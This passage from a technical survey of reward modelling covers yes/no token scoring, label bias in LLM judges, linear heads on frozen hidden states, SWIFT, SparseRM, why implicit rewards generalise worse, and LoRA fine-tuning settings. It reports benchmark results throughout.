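Confidence worked less well for choosing among a model's own solutions. Du and colleagues sampled 16 solutions for each of 500 problems. Picking the most confident solution gave the correct answer on 72.2% of problems, compared with 67.4% for yes-or-no scoring and 55.8% for average log-probability. A majority vote gave 78.2%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised that only to 79.2%.

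The method needs a final answer that a program can find. It also inherits the model's mistakes, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Models that are better at mathematics tend to judge better with this method. Across eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, mathematical ability and RewardMATH scores had a correlation of 0.83. But confidence is a poor guide to other kinds of quality. When Du and colleagues trained a Llama model on correct solutions, it learned more from low-confidence solutions than from high-confidence ones.

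### Asking "Is this answer good?"

Another approach is to add a question after the answer, such as "Is this answer good?", and compare the logits for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. This gives a scoring head without any training. The output layer is a matrix U with one row for each token, and a token's logit is its row multiplied by the hidden state *h*. If the model does nothing further to its logits, then

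score = U[Yes]·h − U[No]·h = w·h, with w = U[Yes] − U[No]

This is the formula for an explicit reward model with the constant *b* set to zero. All the weights in *w* come from the existing output layer. The function σ turns the score into the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only choices. The raw probability of "Yes" can mislead because it also falls when the model is likely to begin its reply with another word.

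The weights of a trained scoring head depend on the preference data. With this method, *w* stays the same, and the researcher changes the reward by asking a different question, such as "Is this answer polite?", which changes what *h* contains. The researcher still has to choose between tokens such as "Yes" and "yes", which have separate rows in U.

This score equals the undiscounted endogenous reward for "Yes" minus that for "No" when the question is the prompt and "Yes" is a complete one-token answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* uses the same structure to analyse what happens when such a model is trained and only U changes.

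### When the label decides the verdict

A model's replies to such questions can depend on the wording of the options. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, now an old model. They showed it short extracts from film reviews, half positive and half negative, and asked it to choose between "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive". It classified all the positive extracts correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

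The model might have been biased towards positive words, the last option or the letter B. When the researchers swapped the labels to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", the model leaned towards "Negative", which ruled out a preference for positive words. They then listed (B) before (A), and the model still leaned towards (B), so the letter was responsible. With the labels (P) and (N), the model classified 75% of the positive and 96% of the negative extracts correctly, which raised overall accuracy from about 58% to 86%.

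The same problem can arise when a model compares two answers labelled A and B. Let *d* be the model's real preference for the first answer, *l* the pull of one letter and *o* the pull of one position. If these simply add up, the four combinations of label and order give

d + l + o, d + l − o, d − l + o and d − l − o

and their average is *d*. Papadatos and Freedman recommend varying labels and order in this way as standard practice, along with checking some of the judgements against human ones. It is best to average the logits rather than the final verdicts. If the pull of the letter B is strong enough, the model picks B all four times and the verdicts tie, although the logits may still contain a preference.

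Scoring each answer separately with "Yes" and "No" avoids part of the problem. A constant bias towards "Yes" raises both answers' scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. A bias that varies with the length or style of the answer can still change it. One check is to also ask whether each answer is bad, reverse the sign of that score, and see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Steering the reply with a few examples

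A written question may not capture the preference a researcher has in mind. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, describe how to supply it through examples instead. Their method changes what happens inside the model while it reads the question, and leaves its weights alone. It works on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The paper's 2025 version sets out three steps:

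1. The researcher writes labelled examples in the form of a question, such as "Does this response meet the criteria?", runs the model on them, and records each head's output at the last token. Averaging over the examples gives one vector per head.
2. A search over 600 rounds of trial and error finds a set of heads for which using these averages best reproduces the labels.
3. For a new answer, the model reads the same question, the averages replace the outputs of the chosen heads, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward.

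In the scoring formula, this changes *h* but not *w*. The inserted vectors are the same for every answer, so they carry no information about which answer is better. They can only change how the rest of the model processes the answer. Inserting them also blocks whatever the replaced heads would have passed on, which may be how the method removes an unwanted influence such as length.

On RewardBench, with up to 130 examples for each category, the steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the better answer 77.2% of the time. The model scored 72.0% when it just named the better answer, and 73.6% after brief fine-tuning on 130 examples. With only 12 examples, steering reached 76.1%. The examples came from the same categories as the test questions, which gives the method an advantage over reward models trained on other data. On the "Chat Hard" category, steering lowered the score slightly, from 58.6% to 57.1%.

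Without steering, token probabilities scored 50.1% on RewardBench, no better than guessing. It is unclear whether this result applies to yes-or-no scoring, because the main text describes a "Yes" question, but the code in the appendix gives the model both answers and asks it to reply "A" or "B".

Chai and colleagues also built PreferenceHack, which tests whether superficial features mislead a method into picking the worse of two answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the worse answers, making them long-winded, list-like or flattering. For each feature, the researchers used 80 pairs as examples and 920 for testing. The table shows how often each method picked the better answer.

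| Model and method | Length (%) | Format (%) | Positivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict in words | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, verdict in words | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, token probability | 17.7 | 50.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steered | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, token probability | 45.5 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, steered | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |

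Qwen's improvement on length is very large, but it could reflect a new bias against long answers rather than resistance to length. In both the 80 examples and the test, the better answer is always a short summary and the worse one is always long-winded, so a model that had learned only "shorter is better" would get a perfect score. The format test has a similar weakness, because the worse answer is always the one rewritten as a list. A fairer test would include pairs in which the longer answer, or the list, is better. Chai and colleagues report that the method also works when some of the examples are labeled wrong.

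### Which methods work on a pretrained model

Starting from a pretrained model matters for studying what pretraining alone contributes to a reward. The endogenous reward requires only next-token probabilities, so it works on a pretrained model, and this is the case its proof covers. But the benchmark results above came from an instruction-tuned model, and only the mathematics training used a pretrained one. With a pretrained model, the prompt has to be ordinary text without a chat template.

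In principle, a model's confidence in the final answer can also serve as a reward without instruction tuning, provided the model can follow a worked solution to its result. However, Du and colleagues' RewardMATH scores for this method all came from instruction-tuned models.

Yes-or-no scoring produces a number on any model, but the number measures quality only if the model responds to the question by judging the answer. A pretrained model may continue the text as if it were a web page or an exam paper. A few solved examples in the prompt, half ending in "Yes" and half in "No", can make the task clear, but an instruction-tuned model is the safer choice. Activation Reward Models also rely on a yes-or-no question. Their examples might make up for a lack of instruction tuning, but this is untested, because the two models in the table that Chai and colleagues steered had both already learned to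 follow instructions.

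## Training only a scoring head on a frozen model

Training a scoring head replaces the output-layer weights used in yes-or-no scoring with weights fitted to preference pairs. If the rest of the model stays frozen, the result is an explicit reward model of the usual form, r = w·h. Fitting it takes seconds or minutes once the hidden states are saved to disk.

### Fitting the head

The procedure has three steps:

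1. Run the starting model once over every answer, with its prompt in front, and save the hidden state at the last token.
2. For each preference pair, subtract the worse answer's vector from the better one's to get d = h_better − h_worse.
3. Find the *w* that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which for each pair is now −log σ(w·d).

The third step is logistic regression on the vectors *d*, without a constant term. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck at a suboptimal *w*. With a penalty on large weights, there is exactly one best *w*, whatever the starting values. Two researchers with the same stored vectors and the same penalty will therefore get the same reward model, which is rarely true of fine-tuning.

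Standard software for logistic regression expects examples of two classes, but here every *d* belongs to the class "better minus worse". *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore adds −*d* with the opposite label for each example. Each added example has the same loss as the original, so the best *w* doesn't change.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, the better answer's is (3, 1) and the worse one's is (1, 2), so d = (2, −1). A training step with step size η changes the weights to

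w + η · σ(−w·d) · d

If *w* starts at (0, 0), both answers score 0 and σ(0) = 0.5. With η = 0.2, the new weights are 0.2 × 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.2, −0.1). The better answer now scores 0.5 and the worse one still scores 0, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The next step will be smaller because the factor of 0.5 drops to σ(−0.5) = 0.38.

The same step also changes the scores of answers outside the pair. An answer with the hidden state (2, 0) gains 0.4, and one with (0, 3) loses 0.3. In general, a new answer's score changes by

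η · σ(−w·d) · (h_new·d)

so it rises if its hidden state lines up better with the better answer's than with the worse one's. The head generalises only through this similarity, and the frozen model decides which answers are similar.

### What it costs

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that much research on reward models could run on stored hidden states, which they call embeddings. They used two heads more flexible than a single weight vector: a three-layer neural network with fewer than 600,000 parameters, and LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees. The table shows how long it took to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate on 4,000. LoRA, used for Gemma, is a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by training only small matrices added to the frozen weights.

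| Reward model | Ordinary processor | Tesla V100 graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on stored hidden states | 8 seconds | not given |
| Three-layer network on stored hidden states | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B fine-tuned with LoRA | not given | 4,755 seconds |

The first two rows leave out the time for running the language model over the answers, which the researcher has to do only once. Storing the hidden states takes little space. The training set has 40,000 prompts for each task with 10 answers each, and each answer's hidden state has 2,048 entries. At four bytes per entry, that comes to about 3.3 gigabytes per task.

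The savings are even larger in evaluation. Testing best-of-500 sampling for three language models on two tasks, with 2,000 prompts per task, requires an ordinary reward model to process 6 million answers. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would take a 2-billion-parameter reward model more than 100 hours on a V100. With stored vectors, scoring one test set of a million answers usually takes less than a minute.

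To demonstrate the method, they repeated earlier research on whether averaging several reward models reduces overoptimisation. They trained and tested 12,000 models in under a day on one server without GPUs. The experiments covered three language models, two tasks, four levels of label noise and five amounts of data, a range that would hardly be feasible with fine-tuned models. Averaging ten models helped, as the earlier papers had found, but it helped less when the labels had almost no errors.

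### How much accuracy the frozen model gives up

Sun and colleagues compared the small heads with fine-tuned models on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They took the labels from a larger "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth, and introduced errors into about 5% to 45% of the labels. The small heads always beat fine-tuned GPT-2. They matched fine-tuned Gemma 2B on harmlessness, and did as well or better when labels were scarce or very noisy. On helpfulness, Gemma 2B overtook them as the labels became cleaner and more numerous.

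Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, measured the gap with much more data. They trained two reward models on Gemma-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version, using pairs of answers from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. For one, they froze the network and trained only a small nonlinear head on top. They fine-tuned the other in the usual way. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar test sets.

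| Test set | Frozen, 40,000 pairs (%) | Fine-tuned, 40,000 pairs (%) | Frozen, 400,000 pairs (%) | Fine-tuned, 400,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 71.2 |

Training on ten times as much data raised the fine-tuned model's score on Unified-Feedback by another 3.3 points but didn't improve the frozen model's. The smaller dataset was apparently enough to train the small head to extract all the information it could use from the hidden states, and more examples couldn't add to that information. *Less is Enough* (2026), which studies synthetic training data, also found that training only the head improved reward models less than LoRA did.

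A frozen model is therefore most competitive when data are limited, as they usually are in a testbed. It would be a poor choice for studying how reward models change with large amounts of data.

### Inflated accuracies

Errors in the test procedure can make a frozen model look far better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) fitted a linear head to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. After training on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs, the head picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of 8,000 other pairs. Always picking the longer answer was right for 51.8%, and a small nonlinear network that scored each answer separately reached 64.9%.

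The first version of the paper reported 84.5% for a linear head and 95.2% for a larger evaluator that reads both answers together, but Kirin withdrew both numbers. The linear head's test examples came from pairs it had also trained on. This mistake is easy to make with mirrored copies, because a random split can put *d* in the training set and −*d* in the test set. Splitting the data by pair before making any copies prevents it.

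The evaluator had learned to favour whichever answer came first, and the test always put the preferred answer first. When Kirin reran the test with the answers swapped, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Averaging the two orders gave 64.7%. A linear head without a constant term can't have this fault, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of w·d.

The paper's second version had a smaller problem. It shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the two answers differ, so the two texts in 7.7% of the test pairs were identical. Cutting from the beginning instead raised the linear head's accuracy by four to five points.

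### Choosing the layer, the token and the penalty

An ordinary reward model computes its score from the last layer's hidden state at the last token. With a frozen model, the researcher can use any layer, but the evidence about which is best is mixed. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states were more alike between answers with the same preference label than between answers with different labels, and that this difference grew steadily with depth. This favours late layers, but the comparison measured overall similarity, and a scoring head can use a direction that contributes little to it.

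In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heads at several depths. Layer 13 of 26 gave the best average accuracy in Gemma-2-2B-it. Layer 31 did best in the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, but they could test only three layers of that model. The best layer may also depend on what the researcher wants to measure. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which fits linear heads to frozen models that read both images and text, found that the layer affects which signals the head picks up. Heads with similar benchmark scores could be good at different things, and a more accurate head wasn't always better at best-of-N selection. A testbed meant to stand in for ordinary reward models should normally use the last layer, even if an earlier one scores a little higher.

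The choice of token matters for a similar reason. If every answer ends with the same end-of-text marker, the last hidden states differ only because of what came before. Kirin instead averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens. An average depends less on any one position, but it includes parts of the prompt. When two answers differ in length, the prompt makes up a different share of each average, so it no longer cancels exactly in *d*.

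A penalty is necessary because the head has so many weights. With 2,048 weights and no more than 2,048 training pairs, some *w* ranks every pair correctly, even if the labels are random, as long as no *d* is a linear combination of the others. In a small testbed, perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the head will rank new pairs correctly, and the researcher should choose the strength of the penalty using pairs outside both the training and test sets.

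The usual penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, shrinks all of them, while a penalty on the sum of their absolute values sets many to exactly zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) tested the absolute-value penalty with a frozen Llama-3.2-1B and reports that it can improve accuracy by at least 3%.

### SWIFT: a linear score from every layer and token

A researcher can also avoid choosing a layer or token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, present SWIFT, which joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector at each token *t*. One set of weights turns this vector into a reward r_t, and another turns it into a gate g_t between 0 and 1 that determines how much the token counts. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

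R = Σ g_t · r_t / Σ g_t

If two tokens have rewards of 2 and −1 and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the answer scores 1.7, while a plain average would give 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters.

Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT separately for each language model and dataset, using 6,000 questions with eight solutions each. Each solution was labeled correct or incorrect, so training required no preference pairs. SWIFT's input is the hidden states that the language model computed while writing the solution, so scoring needs no second large model. The table shows how often best-of-N selection produced a correct answer, averaged over three language models and over 4, 16 and 64 solutions per question. Eurus-7B is a released reward model that the researchers fine-tuned further on the same questions and solutions.

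| Dataset | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B (%) | SWIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Imbue (understanding code) | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.2 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

The comparison with Skywork favors SWIFT, which trained on the same kind of question as the test and on solutions by the same language model. Eurus-7B had that advantage too after its extra training, but SWIFT still did better on all five datasets. A model's hidden states as it solves a problem evidently contain a good deal of information about whether it is getting the problem right. These results don't show whether hidden states would work as well for judging text the model didn't write, which ordinary reward models routinely have to do.

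Reading all 33 sets of hidden states was unnecessary. Using only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 74.5% over the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% using all layers. In a preliminary test, a linear classifier had predicted whether solutions were correct with about 80% accuracy from any single layer. That test pooled solutions to different questions, so the classifier may have gained some of its accuracy by recognising hard questions. Recognising hard questions doesn't help in best-of-N selection, which compares solutions to the same question.

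The tokens that contributed most to SWIFT's scores were numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the model's turn. This fits the earlier finding that a model's confidence in its final answer predicts correctness better than the probability of the whole solution does.

### SparseRM: a score from sparse features

The entries of a hidden state have no obvious individual meaning, so the weights of an ordinary head are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to rewrite a hidden state *z* as a combination of a few recognisable features. It first computes a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the hidden state from it:

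f = ReLU(A·z + a), and ẑ = B·f + b

Here *A* and *B* are matrices, *a* and *b* are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ · Σ|f_i|. The first term keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original, and the second pushes most entries of *f* to zero. Each entry of *f* has its own column in *B*, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. Ideally, each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a refusal or a false claim.

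Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that others had trained for Gemma and Llama models. They counted how often each feature was active in the better and the worse answers, then picked the 128 features most skewed towards the better answers and the 128 most skewed towards the worse ones. A small neural network with about 130,000 weights computes the score from the inner products of the hidden state with the directions of these 256 features. For the safety tests, they trained it on only 1,000 preference pairs.

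The researchers also tested other inputs from the same layer of Gemma-2-9B-it. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer on two safety datasets and one truthfulness dataset.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF (%) | Red-Teaming (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the chosen features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Chosen directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
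| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions do almost as well as the ones SparseRM chooses, which shows how widely the information is spread through the hidden state. A high score for SparseRM is therefore weak evidence that its 256 features are the ones that matter. The sparse features offer interpretability but were slightly less accurate than the whole hidden state.

Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data written by the language model itself. Models trained on data filtered by SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than models trained on data filtered by a reward model that uses the whole hidden state. The researchers attribute this to SparseRM's features being more stable on unfamiliar text, but differences this small need repeated runs to confirm.

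All these accuracies are far above the 61.5% that Kirin found on HH-RLHF. The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap, since telling a harmful answer from a safe one is much easier than predicting which of two reasonable answers a person liked more.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

Freezing the network also lets researchers work out exactly how explicit and implicit reward models learn. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues ask why earlier research had found that implicit reward models are usually worse than explicit ones at ranking new answers, even though the two can share the same starting model, data and Bradley–Terry loss.

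Razin and colleagues proved that a model with an implicit reward can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This rules out one proposed explanation, that the model has the harder task of learning both because an implicit reward rises only when the answer becomes more probable. If the implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, it can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that factor is 2 and the starting probability is one in a billion, the model may rank answers perfectly while writing a correct one only twice in a billion attempts.

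They confirmed this with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The researchers started with Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with about 1 billion parameters, and trained both kinds of reward model from it on 1,000 ten-point graphs. On 200 new graphs, the explicit model picked the valid route 98.0% of the time and the implicit one 99.3%. When asked to write a route, the implicit model never produced a valid one.

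Their own explanation comes from following a single training step with frozen hidden states. As in the example with two-dimensional vectors, an explicit score changes in proportion to h_new·(h_better − h_worse), so the words of the answers affect this change only through their hidden states. If the starting model gives "certainly" and "yes" similar hidden states, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

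For an implicit reward, the researchers freeze the hidden states and train the output layer. The change is then a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the hidden states just before the two tokens by a coefficient ρ, and terms from the worse answer are subtracted. For a new token *a* and a training token *b*,

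ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + Σ P(v in a's place) · P(v in b's place)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose the model would write "yes" or "sure" with equal probability in both places, and the better training answer has "yes". If the new answer also has "yes", then ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. If it has "sure", then ρ = 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. The step that raises the reward for "yes" lowers it for "sure", although the two mean the same, because they compete for probability.

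When answers are one token long, training changes only the output-layer rows of tokens that appear in the training answers. Two new tokens therefore keep the same difference in log-probability as before, so their implicit rewards stay equal and the model can rank them no better than chance. An explicit head trained for long enough without a penalty will rank two new answers correctly whenever the max-margin separator does. That separator is the smallest *w* for which w·d is at least 1 on every training pair. The head's success therefore depends on whether the frozen hidden states put new good answers on the same side of the separator as old ones.

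### Paraphrases and new subjects

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of both kinds of model on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The better answers agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the worse ones disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. These results are averages over four starting models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

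A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, and means the implicit models almost always ranked the worse answer above the better one. The choice of phrases may have contributed. Two of the four worse training answers began with "My judgement", and the reworded better answers in the test began with "My response". A model that had learned to make "My" less likely at the start of an answer would therefore penalise the better answers. This would still be reliance on particular tokens, but another set of paraphrases might have given a result nearer 50%.

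The experiment trained every weight, so it doesn't directly test a frozen model. But the researchers also computed the max-margin separator from the hidden states of the starting models. This separator ranked 100% of the reworded pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% for pretrained ones, so agreement and disagreement were already easy to tell apart before any preference training.

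The wider comparison used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of chat preferences, or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. The table shows average accuracy, again with all weights trained.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
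| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and programming | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. When the subject changed, implicit models did as well or better, depending on the test set. After training on chat, implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics, compared with 51.3% for explicit models, but the two were level on RewardMATH. After training on mathematics, implicit models scored 74.0% on programming, compared with 60.4% for explicit models, and both kinds did slightly worse than guessing on chat.

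The implicit models scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat, but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. The lower score fits the idea that training on mathematics had taught them the surface form of the RewardMATH solutions. The theory doesn't explain why they did so well after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations for the gap. Explicit models that averaged the hidden states of all the answer's tokens behaved like ordinary explicit models, and implicit models without the reference model behaved like ordinary implicit ones. The difference therefore seems to come from how the reward is computed. A researcher who finds that an implicit reward favours a certain word should check the finding on an explicit model before assuming it holds for both.

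### What a frozen network leaves out

The network below the head is unchanged from the original language model, so this kind of testbed can show what that model already represents. If a head trained on human preferences rewards long answers, the original model must already have represented length, or something correlated with it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers can change the labels, refit the head in seconds and check whether *w* changes.

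This testbed can't show how preference training changes a network's internals, because the network stays frozen. A given text produces the same hidden states whether the labels favor honesty, length or no particular quality. Tracing a score back through the layers would therefore show how a language model computes features that turned out to be useful for scoring, but not how a reward model learns to compute them.

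A frozen model lacks the changes that fine-tuning makes, and these can be large, as the 8-point gap in Yang and colleagues' experiment with 400,000 pairs showed. Fine-tuning can also do harm. When they kept the output layer and trained the model to keep predicting the text of good answers, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 73.2% on Unified-Feedback, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on the unfamiliar HHH-Alignment test. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently damaged features that would have helped on new kinds of data. A frozen testbed can't reproduce that damage, so it may look more robust than the reward models it stands in for.

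These limits apply to freezing a starting model. Huang and colleagues froze the language model inside an existing reward model and updated only the head and a small added component, so the network kept whatever changes its earlier preference training had made. A researcher could also fit the same kind of head to a starting model and to a released reward model built on it. If the head on the reward model is more accurate, preference training has made the preference easier to read, but the comparison doesn't show how the network learned this. Observing that process requires training the network as well.

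## Fine-tuning a small reward model on labels with a known rule

A researcher with a small budget can also train the layers beneath the scoring head, using models of roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tens of thousands of preference pairs. Choosing the labels takes as much thought as choosing the model, because only some kinds of label let the researcher know what the reward model should have learned.

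### Training thin matrices instead of whole layers

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight. For each weight, the computer has to store its value, its gradient and two running averages used by Adam, the usual optimiser. At four bytes per number, a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 64 gigabytes of memory, plus more to process the training text.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. To each frozen weight matrix W it adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices:

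W′ = W + s · B·A

If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and the researcher chooses a rank of 16, then B is 2,048 by 16 and A is 16 by 2,048. Together they have 65,536 entries, or 1.6% of the 4.2 million in W. The constant s scales the change to W. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. The frozen weights can be stored at two bytes each, which brings the 4-billion-parameter model down to 8 gigabytes plus a little for the adapters. The scoring head is new and small, so the researcher trains all of it.

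LoRA also lets a researcher switch off the changes that training made below the head, or halve them by halving s, and score the same answers again, because those changes are all in B·A. However, an adapter of rank 16 can shift a layer's output in only 16 directions out of 2,048, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have. A study of how preference training alters a network should therefore include at least one fully fine-tuned model for comparison. Full fine-tuning of a model with 0.6 billion parameters needs only about 10 gigabytes of memory.

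### Settings that have worked

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained small reward models on labels from a larger reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* compared many starting models on the same data. The settings in all three papers are for the Bradley–Terry loss and are a reasonable place to begin.

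| Study | Starting models | Preference data | Passes | Pairs per update | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | Pretrained Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | 600 to 300,000 pairs | 1 | 600 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia, 7M to 1.3B | 46,000 pairs | 5 | 32 | 10⁻⁵ |
| *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice* | 40 chat models, 0.5B to 10.3B | HelpSteer2-Preference | 1 | 64 | best of ten, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

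Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so it is worth trying several, and this takes little compute. The comparison of starting models covered ten learning rates and two kinds of training loss for each of 40 models, and all its experiments together took about 4,500 GPU-hours, or less than six per run.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as much data helped a great deal, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference. Aouad and colleagues used newer starting models and found a smooth improvement from 600 comparisons upwards. The best quality they could reach by selecting answers with the reward model grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the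 number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons gives about half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000.

However, their runs varied the amount of data and the number of updates together. Each run made one pass over its data with 600 pairs per update, so the smallest run made one update and the largest made 500. The experiment by Gao and colleagues with repeated passes suggests that the amount of data matters more than the number of updates.

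Each configuration also needs several runs with different random seeds, because a quirk that appears in one run out of five may be due to the seed. The seed determines the scoring head's initial weights and the order of the training pairs. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds. Combining the five gave clearly better results than a typical one alone, so the models must have made different mistakes.

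For a testbed, it is better to save checkpoints often and keep them all, since they show whether a model learned to favour long answers before it learned to favour correct ones. In the comparison of starting models, a checkpoint was saved every 20 updates, but only the most accurate was kept.

### Choosing the starting model

Developers often build reward models on Meta's Llama models out of habit. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench were built on models from the Llama 3 series. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice* divided its 40 models into three size groups and compared each with the Llama model in its group. The best alternatives scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently among them.

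These differences are large enough to spoil an experiment. If a researcher trains one rule into a Llama model and another into a Qwen model, a gap between the results could come from either the rule or the starting model. The starting model should stay the same unless it is being studied, as it was when Christian and colleagues compared Llama with Gemma.

Public benchmarks are only a rough guide to choosing which model to fine-tune. Scores on several of them correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy, but they were poor at identifying the few best models. A formula that combined two programming tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and parameter count did better.

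The study also trained reward models from different versions of Llama-3.1-8B, three of which are successive stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot. The scores are percentages on RewardBench.

| Starting model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after training on example answers | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
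| Tülu 3 after preference training | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's own Instruct version | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Training on example answers brought almost all the benefit, and the later stages lowered the score by 3% to 5%. The study had intermediate stages for only one chatbot, so other chatbots may not show the same drop. Still, a version like the one in the second row is attractive for a testbed because it can follow instructions but hasn't yet gone through preference training. A pretrained model is cleaner still, since it has had neither kind of training, but it scored about 11 points lower here.

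### Reward models with 150 to 400 million parameters

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) built reward models much smaller than usual from ModernBERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words and reads text in both directions. The prompt contains an instruction and two answers, and ends with a sentence that has a blank where the number of the better answer should go. The model fills the blank with 0 or 1.

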